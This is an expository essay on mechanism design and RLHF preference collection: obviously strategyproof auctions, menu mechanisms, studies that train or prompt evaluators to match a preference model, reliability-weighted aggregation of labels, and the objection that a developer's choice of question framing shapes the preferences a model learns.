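Real bidders often fail to see that bidding their true value is their best strategy in a second-price auction. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) compares the sealed-bid version with an ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. In theory the two are equivalent, because the price at which a bidder plans to quit has the same effect as a sealed bid. But when a 1987 experiment randomly assigned people to one or the other, they behaved as the theory predicts in the ascending auction but not in the sealed-bid one, where people tend to bid too much.

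*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an explanation. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the point where any other strategy first departs from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of keeping to it. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy. The table applies this test to Ana, who values the bicycle at 60.

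| Ana's decision | Worst result of the honest choice | Best result of the other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: bid 60 or 70 | Loses the bicycle, gains 0 | Wins at a price of 0, gains 60 |
| Clock at 35: stay in until 60, or quit now | Gains 0 | Gains 0 |
| Clock at 60: quit, or stay in | Gains 0 | Gains at most 0 |

To see that a sealed bid of 70 is a mistake, Ana has to compare how it and a bid of 60 would do against each bid her neighbours might make. With the clock, she only has to notice that quitting early gains her nothing and staying in too long can only cost her money.

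In Li's experiment, people followed the dominant strategy more often with the clock than with sealed bids. But Li's definition may not explain the whole improvement, because a change of display can reduce mistakes even if the rules stay the same. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a version of the sealed-bid auction in which people submit a bid and then watch a clock determine the result. Li's definition predicts no improvement from this display, but it removed about half of the difference in untruthful bidding between the sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals drop out. When experimenters added the clock's features one at a time, letting people bid on the moving clock did not significantly reduce untruthful bidding further, but letting them see rivals drop out did.

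*Menu mechanisms* simplify the task in another way, by having participants choose step by step from what they might receive instead of reporting a complete ranking. Suppose a data vendor has batches on medicine, law and cooking for three contractors. In a direct mechanism, all three rank the batches. In a menu mechanism, Nadia picks a batch, Pavel picks one of the remaining two, and Ruth gets the last. Mackenzie and Zhou (2022), in *Menu mechanisms*, show that such procedures reveal less private information, and cite experiments suggesting that people find them simpler. But taking turns is slower and can cause bottlenecks.

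The designer of a menu mechanism must also decide what participants can see. Suppose there are only two batches. Pavel names his choice first, but Nadia has priority, so she gets the batch she names and Pavel gets the other. If Nadia can see Pavel's choice and always copies it, he does better by naming the batch he likes less. Hiding his choice from her removes this incentive. Mackenzie and Zhou note that hiding information protects honest participants from such reactions, but revealing it makes it easier to recognise that honesty is the best strategy.

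Neither idea helps much with a model that everybody shares. Mackenzie and Zhou's procedures carry out rules that are already strategyproof, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem still applies. Even a majority vote between two outputs isn't obviously strategyproof. Suppose Iris prefers A. A may win even if she votes for B, and B may win even if she votes for A, so the best result of the wrong vote is better for her than the worst result of the right one. Most people would probably still see which way to vote. Both ideas also assume stable rankings. Type A chatbot users, who switch from x to y when z disappears, might choose differently as a menu shrinks.

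The auction experiments tested people bidding for objects, so a developer shouldn't assume that evaluators would improve by a similar amount. A bidder learns whether she has won and at what price, whereas an evaluator usually doesn't see what effect her label has. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) use AI as the bidder in these auctions, so they don't test evaluators either.

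### Teaching evaluators how to judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to choose in the way the training formula assumes. Researchers who find a mismatch between the formula and people's choices usually look for a better formula.

Participants learned a delivery game in which a van loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Two ways to judge a path are by its *score so far*, the points the van gained along it, and by its *best possible final score*, which adds the most the van could still earn from where the path ends. A path that picks up a coin but leads away from the destination may do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

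The researchers tried three interventions, each with a separate control group:

- *Showing the quantity.* Participants saw one of the two measures next to each path, with no instruction to use it.
- *Training.* Participants learned to calculate one of the measures and practised choosing by it, with feedback.
- *Rewording.* Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judging by score so far, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judging by the best possible final score.

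The table shows how often choices agreed with the intended measure, first in the control group and then with the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
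| Rewording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect. Training people in the harder measure didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because it tired them. The question about immediate outcomes raised agreement by ten percentage points, while the one about decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, another new question significantly shifted choices towards a measure the researchers hadn't intended.

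The training and rewording groups were very small. The significance tests also treat several hundred choices as independent observations, although each person made about 50 of them, so the tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

When people's choices fitted the assumed measure better, the resulting reward models usually led to better driving of the van. Training people to judge by the score so far was an exception. Their choices fitted that measure more closely, but the resulting reward models did comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in the measure.

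Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves, but the two are hard to separate in practice. They asked the trained participants how often they agreed with the measure they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had learned the best possible final score averaged 6.3, while those who had learned the score so far averaged only 4.2. The second group was labelling by a standard it only partly accepted. That is fine if evaluators are meant to apply the designers' standards, but it makes the labels poor evidence of what the evaluators themselves want.

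The researchers could check their results because they had taught everyone the true value of each event in the game. A developer who asks evaluators about chatbot answers has no such values to show them, and can't easily tell whether training has clarified their preferences or replaced them. The study didn't test language-model outputs. The researchers expect the approach to be most useful for long tasks with many steps.

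### Estimating who is reliable

A developer can also leave the question alone and correct the answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate the preferred output in each pair and the reliability of each evaluator together. Their algorithm uses provisional answers to estimate how often each evaluator is right, uses those estimates to improve the answers, and repeats this until both settle. It then gives each pair a training weight of

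½ × (1 + tanh(s / λ))

where s is 1 if the evaluators who chose a side all agree and 0 if they split evenly after weighting by reliability. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and λ is a setting that controls how strongly agreement counts. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable evaluators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51. Training on majority labels would normally treat the two pairs alike. However, even an evenly split pair that stays in the training set keeps a weight of 0.5. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard preference training.

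Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability parameter β (beta) to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))]

β is 1 for a careful evaluator, 0 for someone who clicks at random, and −1 for someone who systematically favours the worse output. The method estimates each evaluator's β along with the scores, without golden questions. Shejole and colleagues report that it outperformed other methods on real and artificial data, especially when many evaluators were careless.

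Both methods assume a single underlying preference. When a fifth of evaluators reported the opposite of what they thought, standard training estimated a true gap of 1 as 0.57. With enough labels, the method of Shejole and colleagues can give the dishonest evaluators a β of −1 and recover the true gap. But it would do the same if that fifth sincerely had the opposite tastes, and would count each of their votes for B as evidence for A rather than just ignoring it.

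Huang and colleagues say that their "latent true preference" is a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. Even so, their method can classify people with unusual tastes as unreliable.

Agreement between evaluators also can't reveal a frame that influences all of them in the same way. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model, FactorBT, which can correct for such influences if the developer varies and records them. For example, an evaluator might judge on merit 80% of the time and otherwise click on the left-hand output. If the gap in favour of A is 1, she will choose A 78% of the time when it is on the left and 58% when it is on the right. The model can use this difference to estimate her habit and remove its effect. Position is an easy case because nobody thinks it should matter, whereas somebody has to decide which effects of wording count as bias.

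### The objection that the frame decides

This leads to a more basic objection to using human preferences as a guide:

1. For some comparisons, evaluators' answers depend on the frame.
2. The developer has to use some frame.
3. The answers themselves don't show which frame is right.
4. By choosing a frame, the developer therefore partly chooses the answer, so its own values enter before training combines any labels.

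The first premise is true of only some comparisons. In the delivery game, showing a number next to each path was enough to change many choices, but evaluators are much more consistent when one output is clearly better. The second premise is hard to deny, since a random order or an unticked box is also a choice of frame. De Clippel observes that a designer who can choose among frames can implement more rules than one who can't. This flexibility helps the designer but is a problem for anyone who wants evaluators' answers to constrain the developer.

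The third premise is the most doubtful, because there are sometimes good reasons to trust one frame over another. Where it holds, though, better incentives won't help, because evaluators can be completely honest under both wordings and still give different answers. The objection doesn't depend on bad intentions either, since a developer who copies a standard question from an earlier project has still chosen a frame.

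### What a developer can do when frames conflict

In the example of the operation, suppose 70% of evaluators prefer output A, which recommends it, when the prompt mentions a 90% survival rate, but only 40% do when it mentions a 10% death rate. If the developer averages the two results with equal weights, A's share is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

and A wins. If the survival wording has weight w instead, A's share is 40% + w × 30%, so A wins only if w is more than a third. With a weight of a quarter, A gets 47.5% and loses. The difference in the trained model can be large. With a light penalty (τ = 0.1) and two outputs that start equally likely, the model recommends the operation 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

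Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the average depends on what counts as a separate frame. If the developer adds two slightly different versions of the death-rate prompt and 40% prefer A under each, the average of the four results is again 47.5%. The developer could weight wordings by how often patients use them, but a common wording isn't necessarily a good one.

Another option is to keep only the comparisons on which the majority is the same in every frame. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and makes the remaining labels more trustworthy. But the model still has to answer questions about operations. Without labels for them, its answers will depend on the starting model and what it has learned from other comparisons, both of which reflect the developer's earlier decisions. The developer also decides how many frames to test, and testing fewer makes disagreement less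 likely. Removing inconsistent evaluators instead of comparisons changes whose views count, and in PluriHarms it changed some of the majority's harm classifications.

Recording the frame with each label takes little effort and lets other people check how much a result depends on it. The record should include the wording, the number and order of outputs, and what the developer told evaluators about the purpose of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe they are training a system. But a record doesn't determine which answer the model should learn. If the developer gives the frame to the reward model as an input, the model may learn to recommend an operation when patients mention survival and advise against it when they mention death.

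The best reply is to justify choosing one frame because it gives evaluators more information. A prompt stating that 90 patients in 100 survive and 10 die includes all the information in the other two prompts. The developer can reasonably prefer the answers to it without first deciding whether A or B is better, so the third premise is false in this case. The reply doesn't work when frames differ in emphasis instead of information. Asking about "immediate outcomes" or "decision-making" gives evaluators no new information about the van's path, so the developer has to choose between those questions by deciding what the model should learn to value.

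How much this matters depends on the evaluators' role. If they are extending the designers' judgement, the designers' values are supposed to determine the answer, and a frame that conveys those values accurately is a clear instruction. The objection is much more serious if evaluators are supposed to have authority over the developer, because the developer could influence their decision through its choice of words. The developer could show them the results under each wording and let them choose, but the wording of that question could influence them too.
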